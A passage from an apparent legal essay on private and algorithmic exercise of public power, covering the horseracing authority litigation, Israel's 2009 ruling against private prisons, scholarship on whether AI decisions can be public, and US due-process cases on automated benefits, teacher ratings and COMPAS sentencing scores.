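Even where the Constitution allows an agency to delegate power, the agency needs authority from Congress to do so. The leading case is *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in 2004. Under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, established local telephone companies had to lease parts of their networks to competitors that would be "impaired" without them. Congress assigned the FCC to determine where competitors would be impaired. The FCC passed much of that work to state utility commissions, reasoning that they knew their local markets better.

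The court held that the FCC could not do this. When Congress gives a power to an agency, courts presume that the agency's head may subdelegate it to subordinates. But an agency may subdelegate to outsiders only if it can point to affirmative evidence that Congress allowed it. The court applied this rule to outsiders "private or sovereign", so it made no difference that the state commissions were public bodies.

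The court gave two reasons. Subdelegation to outsiders blurs accountability, because voters and Congress cannot easily tell whom to blame. Outsiders may also pursue their own goals. A state commission, for example, has no particular reason to share the FCC's national perspective.

Under *U.S. Telecom*, agencies may still use outsiders in three ways. They may make an outsider's consent a reasonable condition of federal approval, as when a federal permit requires a tribe or state to agree first. They may have outsiders gather facts. They may also take advice, if they make the final decision themselves. The D.C. Circuit was stricter about advice than the Supreme Court later was. An agency may not rubber-stamp others' decisions "under the guise of seeking their advice", and a vague claim that it kept the final say does not make this lawful.

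The two rulings are compatible because they answer different questions. In *U.S. Telecom* the court interpreted what Congress had authorized, so Congress can change the result by naming an outsider in the statute. *Consumers' Research* concerns what the Constitution allows once an outsider is involved. If the disability statute says only that the commissioner determines claims, the worker could argue under *U.S. Telecom* that the commissioner had no authority to let a company determine them, and could cite the 70 signatures in four hours as evidence. The remedy would be narrower than a constitutional one because Congress could later authorize the same arrangement.

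### Horseracing: the power to write rules

In *Consumers' Research*, the private company advised the agency, which made the decisions. It is harder to say whether a private body may act first and have the agency review its actions later, and courts have disagreed about this in cases on horseracing regulation.

Thirty-eight state systems regulated horse racing until 2020, when the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act replaced much of that regulation with national rules on doping and track safety. The Act gave the leading role to a private nonprofit corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority. The Authority has nine directors, five of them from outside the industry, and the government appoints none of them. Fees from the industry fund it. Owners, trainers and jockeys must register with it and agree to follow its rules. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection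 and competition agency, oversees the Authority.

Under the original statute, the Authority wrote the rules and the FTC had to approve them if they were "consistent" with the Act, so the FTC could not reject a rule as bad policy. When people objected to the Authority's rule on horseshoes, the FTC told them it lacked the power to question the Authority's view. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held the Act unconstitutional because it gave a private body the final say over federal law.

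That ruling is easy to reconcile with *Consumers' Research*, though it seems harsher at first. No horseshoe rule could take effect without the FTC's approval, but the FTC was legally bound to give it. The FCC, by contrast, could change its company's projections whenever it wished, even if it seldom did. Under these cases, an agency keeps the power to decide even if it never refuses, but loses that power if it may not refuse on policy grounds.

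Congress amended the Act the following month. The FTC may now "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules. Congress took this wording from the law on securities self-regulation, under which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for brokers. Every appeals court to consider the amended horseracing Act has agreed that the change fixed the problem with rulemaking.

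The challengers argued that a rule the FTC dislikes could bind people temporarily, because the FTC has 60 days after publishing a proposed rule to approve or reject it, and changing a rule by the ordinary process may take longer. Both the Sixth Circuit and Duncan, writing for the Fifth, thought the FTC could prevent this, for example by postponing when new rules take effect.

### Horseracing: the power to enforce them

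The appeals courts disagree about enforcement. The Authority can investigate, search, issue subpoenas, bring charges, impose fines and bans, and sue in federal court. A second private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Welfare Unit, does this work in doping cases. By June 2026 the Authority's website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings. The FTC's role differs from step to step.

| Step the Authority may take | FTC approval beforehand | FTC review afterwards |
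|---|---|---|
| Investigate and search | Not in the statute | None of the search itself |
| Issue a subpoena | Not in the statute, but an FTC rule approved in December 2025 requires it | None in the statute |
| Charge a person and hear the case | Not in the statute | Indirectly, through review of the sanction |
| Impose a fine or ban | Not in the statute | De novo by an administrative law judge, then by the FTC |
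| Sue for an injunction | Not in the statute, but the same rule requires it | None; a court decides the suit |

The Sixth Circuit upheld these powers on December 17, 2025. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton put much weight on the fact that Oklahoma and the other challengers had brought a facial challenge, which attacks a statute in all its applications and fails if the government can show some valid ones. Sutton's example of a valid application is the case of a jockey filmed using the crop excessively. Such a case needs little investigation, and only the penalty is in dispute. The FTC can review that penalty from scratch and suspend it in the meantime.

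Sutton also relied on the FTC's power to write rules. The FTC could require a higher standard of proof, limit searches, or make the Authority ask permission before opening an investigation. How strictly the FTC chose to supervise did not matter, because it had the power to be strict. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about approvals "freely given". Both courts looked to the agency's legal power rather than how often the agency used it.

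On June 11, 2026, the Fifth Circuit reached the opposite result. Judge Duncan reads *Consumers' Research* as a case about advice that had no effect until the FCC acted, but a search takes effect immediately. By the time the FTC reviews a fine, the Authority may have searched a barn, seized records, brought a charge and held a hearing, and the penalty normally applies during the appeal. If the accused settles, the FTC may never examine the case.

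In one case the opinion cites, a veterinarian left two buckets of a newly banned substance in a trailer, and investigators found them two weeks after the ban took effect. The Authority imposed a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban, although it accepted that the veterinarian had forgotten the buckets and had not tried to use the substance on a horse. An administrative law judge upheld the decision, and the FTC declined to hear a further appeal. In another case, the Authority fined a person $55,000 and banned them for four years. That case settled before an administrative law judge had reviewed it.

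Duncan's comparison is to a city that lets private car enthusiasts stop speeding drivers and write tickets, subject to review by the police department and the mayor. The enthusiasts would still be enforcing the speed limit. The comparison is persuasive for stops and searches, which nobody can undo afterwards, but weaker for fines, which the city can refund.

The two courts also disagree about whether the FTC can fix the problem by rule. Duncan reasoned that Congress divided enforcement between the FTC and the private bodies, and that an agency cannot redraw that division. For deceptive sales of horses, Congress let the Authority only "recommend" that the FTC take action, which suggests that Congress knew how to put the FTC in charge when it wanted to. By this reasoning, the December 2025 rule, which requires the Authority to get the FTC's approval for subpoenas and lawsuits, would exceed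 the FTC's power. The Sixth Circuit read the same statute more generously, partly because courts should prefer a reading that keeps a law constitutional. The Authority had proposed the rule itself, and Sutton treated the proposal as proof that the FTC could control enforcement.

The government has more control over some other private enforcers than the FTC has over the Authority. The SEC can enforce FINRA's rules itself, remove FINRA's directors for cause and end FINRA's role altogether. The FTC has none of these powers over the Authority. Under the False Claims Act, private people may sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it, but the government can take over the suit, veto a settlement or have the case dismissed. Duncan relied on both contrasts but declined to say whether the SEC's arrangement with FINRA is constitutional.

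A 2024 D.C. Circuit ruling, *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, suggests a position between those of the two courts. FINRA wanted to expel a brokerage firm through an expedited process, which would have put the firm out of business before the SEC reviewed the expulsion. At a preliminary stage of the case, the court held that FINRA could not expel the firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision, but it left FINRA's other enforcement powers in place. On that approach, an agency can review a penalty after it takes effect only if the agency can still undo the harm.

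This seems a better guide than either horseracing ruling alone. Under the Sixth Circuit's approach, the person whose barn was searched by investigators must bring a separate case, though the court said it would hear one. The jockey on film escapes a penalty under the Fifth Circuit's approach, even though a public agency could check that penalty fully by rewatching the video.

### The Eighth Circuit and the petitions to the Supreme Court

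The Eighth Circuit, which covers seven states from Arkansas to the Dakotas, upheld the rulemaking and enforcement powers in September 2024. One judge dissented in part, agreeing with the Fifth Circuit about enforcement.

In June 2025, three days after *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court set aside the rulings of all three appeals courts and told them to reconsider, without resolving their disagreement. The Sixth and Fifth Circuits each reached the same result as before. As of August 2026, the Eighth Circuit had not ruled again.

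By then the losing side in each of the other two cases had gone back to the Supreme Court. Oklahoma and its allies filed a petition against the Sixth Circuit's ruling on May 15, 2026. The Authority filed one against the Fifth Circuit's ruling on August 10, and the federal government did the same on August 14. The government, in *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues), asked the justices to take the Fifth Circuit case and hold Oklahoma's petition until they had decided it. All the petitions were still pending on September 8, according to the Congressional Research Service.

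The government's argument depends on when a private decision becomes an exercise of public power. Sauer and colleagues also use the riding-crop example, contending that if the FTC can watch the same video and decide again, the Authority's finding is in practical effect a recommendation. They add that the Authority has never issued a subpoena or sought an injunction. Their argument is strongest where the FTC has the same evidence as the Authority and the penalty is on hold. They do not explain how a search could be a recommendation, and instead argue that a facial challenge must fail if other uses of the Act are lawful.

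### Whether there is one private doctrine

All the courts in the horseracing cases assumed that the private nondelegation doctrine exists. Alexander Volokh, a law professor at Emory University, disputes this in *The Myth of the Federal Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2023), an article that Justice Jackson cited in *Consumers' Research*. He argues that courts have used one name for several constitutional limits, and he sorts those limits by the reason a delegation might be unlawful.

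Giver-based limits depend on whether the body giving power away was allowed to do so. Under one such limit, the public nondelegation doctrine, Congress keeps the legislative power if it supplies an intelligible principle, and on this view it doesn't matter whether the recipient is an agency or a company.

Recipient-based limits determine whether a particular recipient may hold a particular power. The main example is the Appointments Clause, which prescribes how the government appoints its officers.

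Application-based limits concern whether the recipient will use the power in a way that violates somebody's rights. Due process is one such limit, and it protects people against biased decision-makers, whether public or private.

Under this scheme, *Schechter* concerned the body giving the power, while *Carter Coal* concerned how the power was applied. The smaller coal producers won because their competitors were setting their costs. The Supreme Court had reached a similar result for a public official in *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), where a mayor who tried liquor cases was paid for that work only when he convicted. If bias is the problem, whether a body can hold the power should depend on whether it has a stake in the outcome, regardless of whether it is public or private.

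Volokh can also cite *Currin v. Wallace* (1939). Congress had let the government require inspection at a tobacco market only if two-thirds of the growers who voted were in favor. The growers were private parties with a stake in the outcome, and no agency could overrule a vote against inspection. The Court upheld the law, reasoning that Congress had made the rule and had merely set a condition for applying it. The decision is hard to reconcile with the view that private bodies may only advise.

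The courts that apply a single doctrine defend it by pointing to the Constitution's structure, which vests legislative, executive and judicial power in three branches. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that if those branches may not trade powers among themselves, they surely may not give unchecked power to anyone outside them. Voters cannot remove the directors of a private corporation, and Congress cannot impeach them. Duncan adds that *Consumers' Research* restated the subordination test and drew on the same coal cases, so lower courts must apply it whatever scholars think of its origins. A practical argument is that private bodies fall outside the Appointments Clause, so without a separate doctrine Congress could escape that clause by handing power to an existing corporation.

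Volokh's argument is strongest against the older cases, where the Court gave brief and mixed reasons. It helps a lower court less now that six justices have applied the subordination test, even though one of them doubts it. But it could still change the outcome for the Authority. The Fifth Circuit rejected the claim that the Authority's directors were biased, because the Act bars people with financial interests in the regulated horses from the board and the challengers had proved no actual conflict. It also rejected the Appointments Clause claim, so its ruling on enforcement rests on the private nondelegation doctrine alone. If the Supreme Court took Volokh's view, the challengers would have to show that the Constitution keeps this particular power from this kind of recipient. They would have some support, since Duncan describes investigating, punishing and suing as executive functions, and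 the Constitution vests the executive power in the President.

Neither the coal cases nor *Consumers' Research* settles whether some powers must stay with the government even when an agency closely supervises the private body. In the Sixth Circuit, both sides accepted that subordination to the agency would be enough to make the delegation constitutional, and Sutton left open whether it always is.

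## Israel's ruling against private prisons

The Supreme Court of Israel has gone further than the American courts. In *Academic Center of Law and Business v. Minister of Finance* (2009), it struck down, by eight votes to one, a statute that would have created the country's first private prison. The state would have kept close control over the company, as the US subordination test requires, but the majority held that supervision could not make the statute constitutional. Shamir's *Privatization* describes the ruling as the first time the court had limited the government's privatization policy.

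### The prison near Beersheba

The Knesset, Israel's parliament, passed Amendment 28 to the Prisons Ordinance in 2004, allowing a company to build and run one prison for up to 800 inmates. Israel's prisons were badly overcrowded, and the state expected the company to do the work for 20 to 25% less than the Israel Prison Service, saving 290 to 350 million shekels over about 25 years. A law school's human rights division and a retired senior prison officer challenged the statute in 2005, and a prisoner later joined them.

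The company would have been responsible for order, discipline and preventing escapes, and for the inmates' health and education. Its governor could order strip searches and urine tests, approve reasonable force during a search, and stop an inmate from meeting a particular lawyer. The statute divided some other powers.

| Matter | The company | The state |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | The governor could order up to 48 hours | Decided on anything longer |
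| Prison offenses | No power to try inmates | Tried and punished them |
| Firearms | Guards could carry them on the perimeter and when escorting inmates outside | Had to give a permit for their use in serious disorder inside |
| Early release | The governor made a recommendation | The parole board decided |

Prison Service inspectors would have worked inside the building. The company had to report incidents, and the state could revoke its permit and take the prison back. Inmates kept the same rights as those in state prisons and could petition the courts. The company's pay could not depend on how many people it held, which removed one incentive to keep them longer.

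The company argued that it was only assisting the state. Israeli administrative law distinguishes assistance from delegation mainly by how much discretion the outsider receives. President Dorit Beinisch, who wrote the leading opinion, thought this was clearly more than assistance. Prison staff have to react immediately to unexpected events, so inspectors can review many of their decisions only afterwards.

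### Why the jailer's identity mattered

The petitioners feared that a company would treat inmates worse to save money. Beinisch found the fear reasonable but doubted that the court could strike down a statute because of something that might happen. The evidence from other countries was mixed, and those countries had different laws. She therefore assumed that conditions in the private prison need not be worse.

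The petitioners won on their other argument, that the transfer of power itself violated the inmates' rights. Beinisch's reasoning on the right to liberty runs as follows:

1. Imprisonment infringes liberty even when it is lawful. A judge authorizes it, but the people who run the prison carry it out every day of the sentence.
2. Only an essential public interest, such as deterrence or rehabilitation, can justify that infringement.
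3. The legitimacy of the imprisonment therefore depends partly on whether the jailer acts mainly for the public interest or for a private one.
4. A company acts first of all for profit, which has nothing to do with the purposes of the sentence.
5. An inmate of a private prison therefore suffers an additional infringement of liberty, even if the sentence and the treatment are identical to those in a state prison.

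The third step is the most open to dispute. A prison sentence could serve a public interest even if the person who locks the cell does it for money, and state prison officers also work for wages. Beinisch based her answer on the institution rather than the individual guard. A state officer belongs to a service that takes orders from an elected government and has a civil service ethos. She also cited the principle that the state has a monopoly on organized force, as well as Hobbes and Locke, who held that the power to punish belongs to the political community.

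Beinisch found a separate violation of human dignity, because a prison run for profit makes its inmates a means of earning money. Drawing on the work of Meir Dan-Cohen, she added that an act can violate dignity because of what society understands it to express, whatever its motives. In her view, Israeli society regarded imprisonment as the state's own responsibility, so giving it to a company expressed disrespect for the inmates. Justice Asher Grunis agreed with her about the violation of liberty but saw no need to decide whether dignity was also violated.

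### Weighing the savings against the rights

Israel's Basic Law on human dignity and liberty, which has constitutional status, allows a statute to infringe these rights if it fits the state's values, has a proper purpose and goes no further than it should. Beinisch accepted that Amendment 28 met the first two conditions. The third is the proportionality test, which has three parts.

The first part is whether the measure is rationally connected to its purpose. Beinisch was willing to assume that the private prison would save money and improve conditions.

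Next, the court asks whether a less harmful measure would achieve the same purpose. One alternative was the French model, in which companies provide services such as food and laundry while the state keeps control of security. The state replied that dividing responsibility this way causes management problems and would not produce the same benefits. Beinisch did not have the evidence to reject that claim, so the statute passed this part of the test too.

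The statute failed the third test, which compares the extra benefit of the measure with the extra harm. Beinisch treated the benefit as mainly financial, because the state could have relieved overcrowding by building ordinary prisons. She also refused to count the inspectors and other safeguards as benefits, since they existed only to offset a danger the statute had created. She concluded that the savings did not justify a continuous infringement of two of the most basic rights, and that if the state wanted better prisons, it should be prepared to pay for them.

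The ruling does not absolutely ban delegating the power to imprison, because the court reached its result by weighing. Beinisch was inclined to read another Basic Law, which makes the government the state's executive branch, as protecting a "hard core" of powers, including imprisonment, that the government must exercise itself. But she left that question open, and took no position on privatizing health, education or other parts of law enforcement. Her reasoning concerns for-profit companies, so it is unclear how it would apply to a charity.

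### The other opinions

Justice Ayala Procaccia voted with the majority because of a risk that Beinisch had set aside, that a private company's staff would abuse prisoners. She thought a company would lack the civil service's training and discipline in the restrained use of force, and that inspectors would often learn of abuses too late. She also disagreed about the statute's main purpose, which she took to be prisoners' welfare. On her view, the weighing was unusual because the prisoners who stood to gain better conditions also stood to lose protection. Beinisch replied that nobody had proved the risk. Procaccia's argument can be tested, because good results from private prisons would weaken it, while Beinisch's does not depend on results.

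Justice Miriam Naor compared the statute directly with the French model. In her view, full privatization might save somewhat more money, though nobody had shown how much. But most of the injury to liberty and dignity came from going beyond the French model to full privatization. She considered the ruling moderate because the Knesset could still choose the French model.

Justice Edmond Levy dissented, arguing that the state had exchanged its powers for powers of supervision rather than given them up, and that the court should have waited to see how the prison worked. He described conditions in state prisons, where some inmates slept on mattresses on the floor for lack of beds. In one isolation wing, according to a 2008 review by the Public Defender's Office, inmates had a bottle and a bag instead of a toilet. The new prison was already built, and to a higher standard than Israel's others,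 as Izenberg reported in the Jerusalem Post, but the ruling stopped the company from opening it.

### Acts that only officials can perform

Beinisch's opinion leaves unclear why a company's acts are not simply the state's acts when the company follows the state's orders exactly. The Israeli legal scholars Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel have tried to explain why. Harel's work had already influenced the case. Procaccia quoted an article of his arguing that only the state should determine and inflict criminal punishments.

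In *The Case Against Privatization*, Dorfman and Harel distinguish conforming to an order from executing it. On their view, a private guard may do everything the state has ordered without the state having acted. This matters because punishment is supposed to condemn the crime, and when a private prison takes an inmate's freedom, the community has not condemned the inmate. Similarly, a hired stranger can recite all the right words of an apology without the offender having apologized. Dorfman and Harel make the same argument about mercenaries, who they say cannot fight for a country's public good in the way its own soldiers can.

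On this account, officials are different because they work within a practice that elected politicians can direct at any time, and they defer to the state's judgment rather than their own. Dorfman and Harel (2015) add in *Against Privatization as Such* that privatization cuts the link between citizens and the decisions made for them, and so weakens their sense of shared responsibility. This concern extends beyond the use of force, so it could also apply to services that the Israeli court left alone.

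In *The Privatized State* (2020), Chiara Cordelli, a political philosopher at the University of Chicago, objects to privatization on grounds of legitimacy. No contract can settle every question in advance, she argues, so private providers make choices that determine other people's rights and duties. Officials can make such choices with democratic authority, but when a company makes them, one private party imposes its will on another, and the state exists to end that kind of dependence. Her objection is stronger the more discretion the provider has, and it applies to welfare offices as well as prisons.

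Volokh (2024) reviews Cordelli's book and a later one by Dorfman and Harel, and calls them the most sophisticated attempts so far at a critique of privatization that does not depend on results. But he thinks many supposedly fundamental critiques are not really about privatization. The argument from profit, for example, would not apply to a prison run by a charity, but it might still apply to a state prison that made money from its inmates' labor. Dorfman and Harel avoid this difficulty because a charity's employees are not officials either.

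### Private prisons in other countries

Medina notes in *The Israeli Supreme Court Decision to Invalidate Prison Privatization* that private prisons operate in dozens of countries. Beinisch acknowledged that no other court had found them unconstitutional. In the United States, Judge Richard Posner had written that prisoners "would be foolish" to make a constitutional argument against being moved to a private prison.

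Beinisch replied that other courts had barely examined the question, and that Britain and the United States, unlike Israel, had a history of private prisons. This is a fair defense of the ruling within Israel, but it makes the ruling harder to apply elsewhere. If the injury to dignity depends on what a society thinks imprisonment means, there may be no injury in a society used to private prisons. Dorfman and Harel cannot rely on national tradition, because their argument is about what it takes to act for any state. They have to accept that private prisons in any country fail to punish in the full sense, which is consistent but hard to believe.

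Medina mainly criticizes the court's analysis as "profoundly non-empirical" and resting on assumptions about how companies behave. The state had made a related argument, that any extra injury existed only in the inmates' feelings. Beinisch answered that the violation was objective, but she cited no survey of what Israelis believed, and their parliament had passed the statute and then failed to repeal it while the court waited. Shamir reports that the ruling won wide public support, which is some evidence for Beinisch's view of Israeli society, though that support came after the ruling.

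In *Debating privatization*, the philosopher Joseph Heath complains of "industrial strength" Kantian arguments. He would rather judge each privatization by how well it works, and observes that some were good and others bad. He mentions that a British Conservative government quietly reversed one prison privatization, so a government that cares only about results can still take a prison back. But Heath's approach cannot explain what would be wrong with a private prison that worked perfectly. Some people will say that nothing would be wrong with it, but anyone who would object to buying criminal verdicts from an accurate and efficient company already accepts that results are not all that matters.

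### Whether a machine can act for the public

Harel and Perl extend this reasoning to software in *Can AI-Based Decisions be Genuinely Public?* (2024). Public institutions already use algorithms in decisions on punishment, welfare and parole. Harel and Perl argue that an AI algorithm's decision cannot count as a public decision, meaning one made in the name of citizens. They say this should be considered before officials are replaced, but they do not call for a ban. Dorfman and Harel make the same claim in *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?* (2024) and connect it to the legitimacy of using AI in place of officials. *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) also treats publicness as a separate problem that would likely remain even if engineers overcame bias and opacity.

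A strong objection to extending Beinisch's reasoning to software is that a state-owned machine isn't run for profit. If the Prison Service built a program to decide which inmates go into isolation, no inmate would be a means to anyone's profit. The ruling therefore gives little direct support to a rule that reserves decisions for humans. It would be more relevant if a company ran the program and set its thresholds.

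The objection does not defeat Dorfman and Harel's argument, which never depended on profit. In their view, obedience is not enough to make a private guard's act an act of the state, because the guard does not take part in the practice through which the state acts. A program does not take part in it either, because it can produce the outputs officials want but cannot defer to the state's judgment or take responsibility for acting in its name.

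Still, the state can defend using a program more easily than using a private guard, because a program has no will of its own that could compete with the state's. If an electronic lock shuts every cell at nine o'clock because the governor set it to, the prison has plainly shut the cells. Software that applies a fixed rule chosen by officials is much like that lock. The argument against delegation is more convincing when a statistical model selects an inmate for isolation using a pattern that no official chose. Nobody acting for the state has then judged that this person should be isolated, even if a governor approves the model's list without reading it.

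## US courts on automated benefits, staff appraisal and sentencing

Most Americans who challenge government software in court have lost care, money or a job, and argue that nobody told them why or gave them a fair chance to object. Courts have often agreed. Challengers rarely argue that a machine cannot exercise public power. Whether they are also entitled to a human decision-maker is a separate question, and the closest thing to an answer is in older cases about how far an official must personally consider the evidence.

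### The duty to hear

In 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture cut the maximum rates that market agencies could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The statute allowed this only after a "full hearing". An examiner took the testimony and an Acting Secretary heard the oral argument, but the Secretary made the findings and signed the order. The agencies alleged that the Secretary had not heard or read any of the evidence or read their briefs, and knew the case only from talking to staff.

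In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an order by the Secretary of Agriculture could not stand if he had made it without considering the evidence or arguments. The Court compared his duty to a judge's and wrote, "The one who decides must hear." It rejected the idea that Congress had given the power to the department as a whole, which would have let one official examine the evidence and another make the findings. Courts treat such findings as conclusive because they assume that the official who made them weighed the evidence, so they have no reason to defer if the official did not.

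The Court allowed examiners to take evidence, competent subordinates to sift and analyze it, and the parties to argue in writing. Had the Secretary assigned the whole matter to the Assistant Secretary, the only issue would have been whether the law permitted that delegation. But here one official heard the argument, and another, who had not heard it, took sole responsibility for the order.

If the benefits statute promises a hearing, the district officer who signed 70 benefit refusals in four hours is in much the same position as the Secretary in *Morgan*. Using software to summarize a medical file is equivalent to having a subordinate sift evidence, which *Morgan* permits, but an officer who looks only at the score has not appraised the evidence. However, the ruling rests on the words "full hearing", and the Court distinguished such proceedings from ordinary executive action, which includes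 many official decisions for which no hearing is promised.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, ruled similarly in 1974. Staff assistants at the National Labor Relations Board, relying on general authorizations, had voted on the members' behalf to deny a company's request for review. Nothing showed that the members normally checked those votes. The court refused to enforce the Board's decision and sent the request back for the members to consider. When someone is legally entitled to a hearing before a particular official, that official has to do some of the work. An agency's unused power to refuse was enough in *Consumers' Research*, but that case concerned a different constitutional limit.

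### The bar on probing officials' minds

It is hard to prove that an official failed to consider the evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court eventually struck down the stockyard order in *Morgan v. United States* (1938), because the agencies had not received a full hearing. The trial court still held more than half a million dollars, so the Secretary reopened the case to fix rates for the years in dispute. When the government asked the trial court to distribute that money under the new rates, the judges let the agencies question the Secretary at length about how much of the record he had studied and whom he had consulted.

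In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the fourth appeal in a dispute then eleven years old, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Secretary of Agriculture should never have been questioned about how he reached his decision. The Court reasoned that judges may not be questioned this way and that officials who do similar work deserve the same respect. The Secretary had held several conferences with the examiner and handled the enormous record much as a judge would.

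The 1936 and 1941 rulings together create a duty that is difficult to enforce. Later courts have allowed some questioning of officials where there is a strong showing of bad faith, but a claimant who only suspects that an official signed without reading can seldom make one. Software may make the duty easier to enforce, because a case-management system can record when an officer opened a file and for how long. A claimant who obtained that log could show, without questioning the officer, that nobody opened the medical evidence. Courts have not settled whether such a log is ordinary evidence or another way of probing the official's mind.

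### The disability grid

An agency can also leave its officials less to decide. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983) concerned a table that the Social Security Administration uses for disability claims. To qualify, claimants must be unable to do their old job or any other substantial work that exists in the national economy. Until 1978 the agency called vocational experts to testify about what other work a claimant could do. Critics said the experts treated similar claimants differently, and by 1981 the agency was receiving about 2.3 million claims a year.

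The agency replaced much of this testimony with a grid of four factors: physical ability, age, education and work experience. An administrative law judge, the official who hears the claim, first decides where the claimant falls on each factor. If the combination matches one of the grid's rules, the rule determines whether suitable work exists.

Carmen Campbell was a 52-year-old hotel maid with a back condition. The administrative law judge found that she could still do light work, that her education was limited and that her past jobs were unskilled. Under the grid, those findings meant she was "not disabled". An appeals court reversed because the agency had not named any specific job that she could do.

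The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the grid. It separated two questions the older procedure had mixed together: what Campbell herself could do, and how many jobs exist for people with given abilities. She was entitled to a hearing on the first. The second has the same answer for every claimant, so the agency could settle it once, in a regulation, after giving the public a chance to comment. The Court also noted that claimants could offer evidence that the grid did not fit them, and that under the regulations, judges were not to apply the age categories "mechanically" in borderline cases.

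Engstrom describes this as approval of a coarse algorithm. He thinks today's Court would probably also accept a machine-learning system for disability claims, even one whose individual results could not be explained, if the agency had disclosed its data and general approach for public comment. *Campbell* only partly supports that prediction, though it may be right. A neural network that processes medical reports and returns a yes or no merges the two questions that the Court separated, so there is no obvious point at which a claimant can accept the general rule but show that it does not fit their case.

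The hypothetical benefits agency would have trouble relying on *Campbell* because its pass mark of 60 came from a company and the public never had a chance to comment on it.

### Care budgets in Idaho

Idaho's Medicaid program pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home or in the community. The state assessed each person's needs and entered the results into a formula that set an annual budget. When budgets fell sharply in 2011 and families asked why, officials at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The case that followed, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, became a class action for about 4,000 people.

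The plaintiffs first won on the issue of notice. Federal judge B. Lynn Winmill ordered the state to restore budgets until it could explain the cuts properly, and an appeals court agreed in 2015. The plaintiffs' experts then examined the formula. The state had built it from historical records but had discarded most of them as incomplete or unreliable, and some of the remaining records were also flawed.

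In March 2016 Judge Winmill held that the budget tool violated due process because it produced arbitrary results for many people. He also found the appeals process inadequate, since participants could not challenge a budget effectively without knowing the standards behind it or having suitable help. The state had to fix the formula, test it regularly and improve its notices and appeals. A 2017 settlement committed the state to developing a new system. The ruling did not prevent that system from using a formula.

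In the Idaho case, the judge unusually examined the quality of the tool as well as the procedure around it. The single class action also covered everyone whose budget the formula set, which partly answers the objection that individual appeals leave a faulty system in place. But it took four years and required expert statisticians and lawyers whom few claimants could have afforded.

### Home care in Arkansas

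Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to an assessment and gave each group a fixed number of hours. Nurses still asked the questions but could no longer adjust the result. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, saw her care fall from 56 hours a week to 32. Litigation later exposed errors in the software, including one that left out cerebral palsy when calculating some people's hours.

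State officials defended the change as fairer because nurses had given different numbers of hours to people with similar needs. The same argument had supported the disability grid. But the Social Security Administration had published its grid and invited comment, while Arkansas had not made clear in its notice of rulemaking that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgment.

The plaintiffs won *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* because of this omission. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting them, finding that they would probably succeed under the state's law on rulemaking. A trial judge permanently barred the method in May 2018, then blocked the department's attempt to restore it through an emergency rule.

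A separate federal case, *Jacobs v. Gillespie*, addressed what the department owed the people whose hours it cut. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman read the 2016 ruling as setting a higher standard for software that determines an outcome, under which the agency must understand its model and be able to explain the resulting decisions. Even on that reading, the department did not have to give the decision back to nurses. It could have used the same algorithm if it had adopted it openly and explained the results.

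### Teachers' scores in Houston

The Houston school district rated teachers with a statistical model that compared their students' test results with the results the model had predicted. SAS Institute, the company that ran the model, kept its source code secret, even from the district. Teachers could lose their jobs because of low scores. At one point the district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers whom the model rated ineffective.

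In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith considered whether the district could use the model this way. The teachers' expert had limited access and could not reproduce the scores, and the district had never checked them. The model calculated teachers' scores together, so correcting one could change others. For that reason, the district would not promptly correct a mistake even after finding one.

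Judge Smith allowed the procedural due process claim to go to trial because teachers facing dismissal had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were right. He rejected the claim that the model was too irrational to use at all. The Constitution requires little more than some rational connection between the measure and improving schools, and a flawed measure of teaching can still have one.

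The district argued that it could not disclose information that belonged to SAS. Judge Smith accepted that the company could keep its secrets, but reasoned that the district would then have to give up its policy of using secret methods to dismiss teachers. The case settled that October. The district agreed not to use the scores to end a teacher's contract while the teacher had no way to verify them, and paid $237,000 toward the union's legal costs.

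### Risk scores at sentencing

Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, had less success challenging a secret formula. He pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk that an offender will commit another crime, which put him at high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison, but later said the sentence would have been the same without them.

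In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he could not test the formula's accuracy because the company would not disclose it, that the tool scored him by what groups of similar people had done, and that it used his sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that he could check the personal information that went into the score and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence.

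The court did restrict how judges may use the tool. A risk score may not determine whether a person goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the "determinative factor" in deciding whether to supervise them in the community. Judges must explain what else supports the sentence. Reports that contain scores must also carry written warnings, for example that the formula is secret and that some studies have found such tools disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.

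This rule comes closest to requiring a human decision, because a judge who simply followed the score would break it. Yet Coglianese and Lai cite *Loomis* as evidence that courts will tolerate algorithms that leave a human "in the loop". Both readings are fair, because the Wisconsin court reserved the sentence for the judge but relied on the judge's own account of what influenced it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case.

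Houston's teachers could win a challenge to the secrecy of their scores because the scores might decide whether they lost their jobs, whereas Loomis's challenge failed because the court treated his score as one consideration among several. An agency therefore has a legal reason to describe its software as advisory, however its staff use it.

### Michigan's fraud findings

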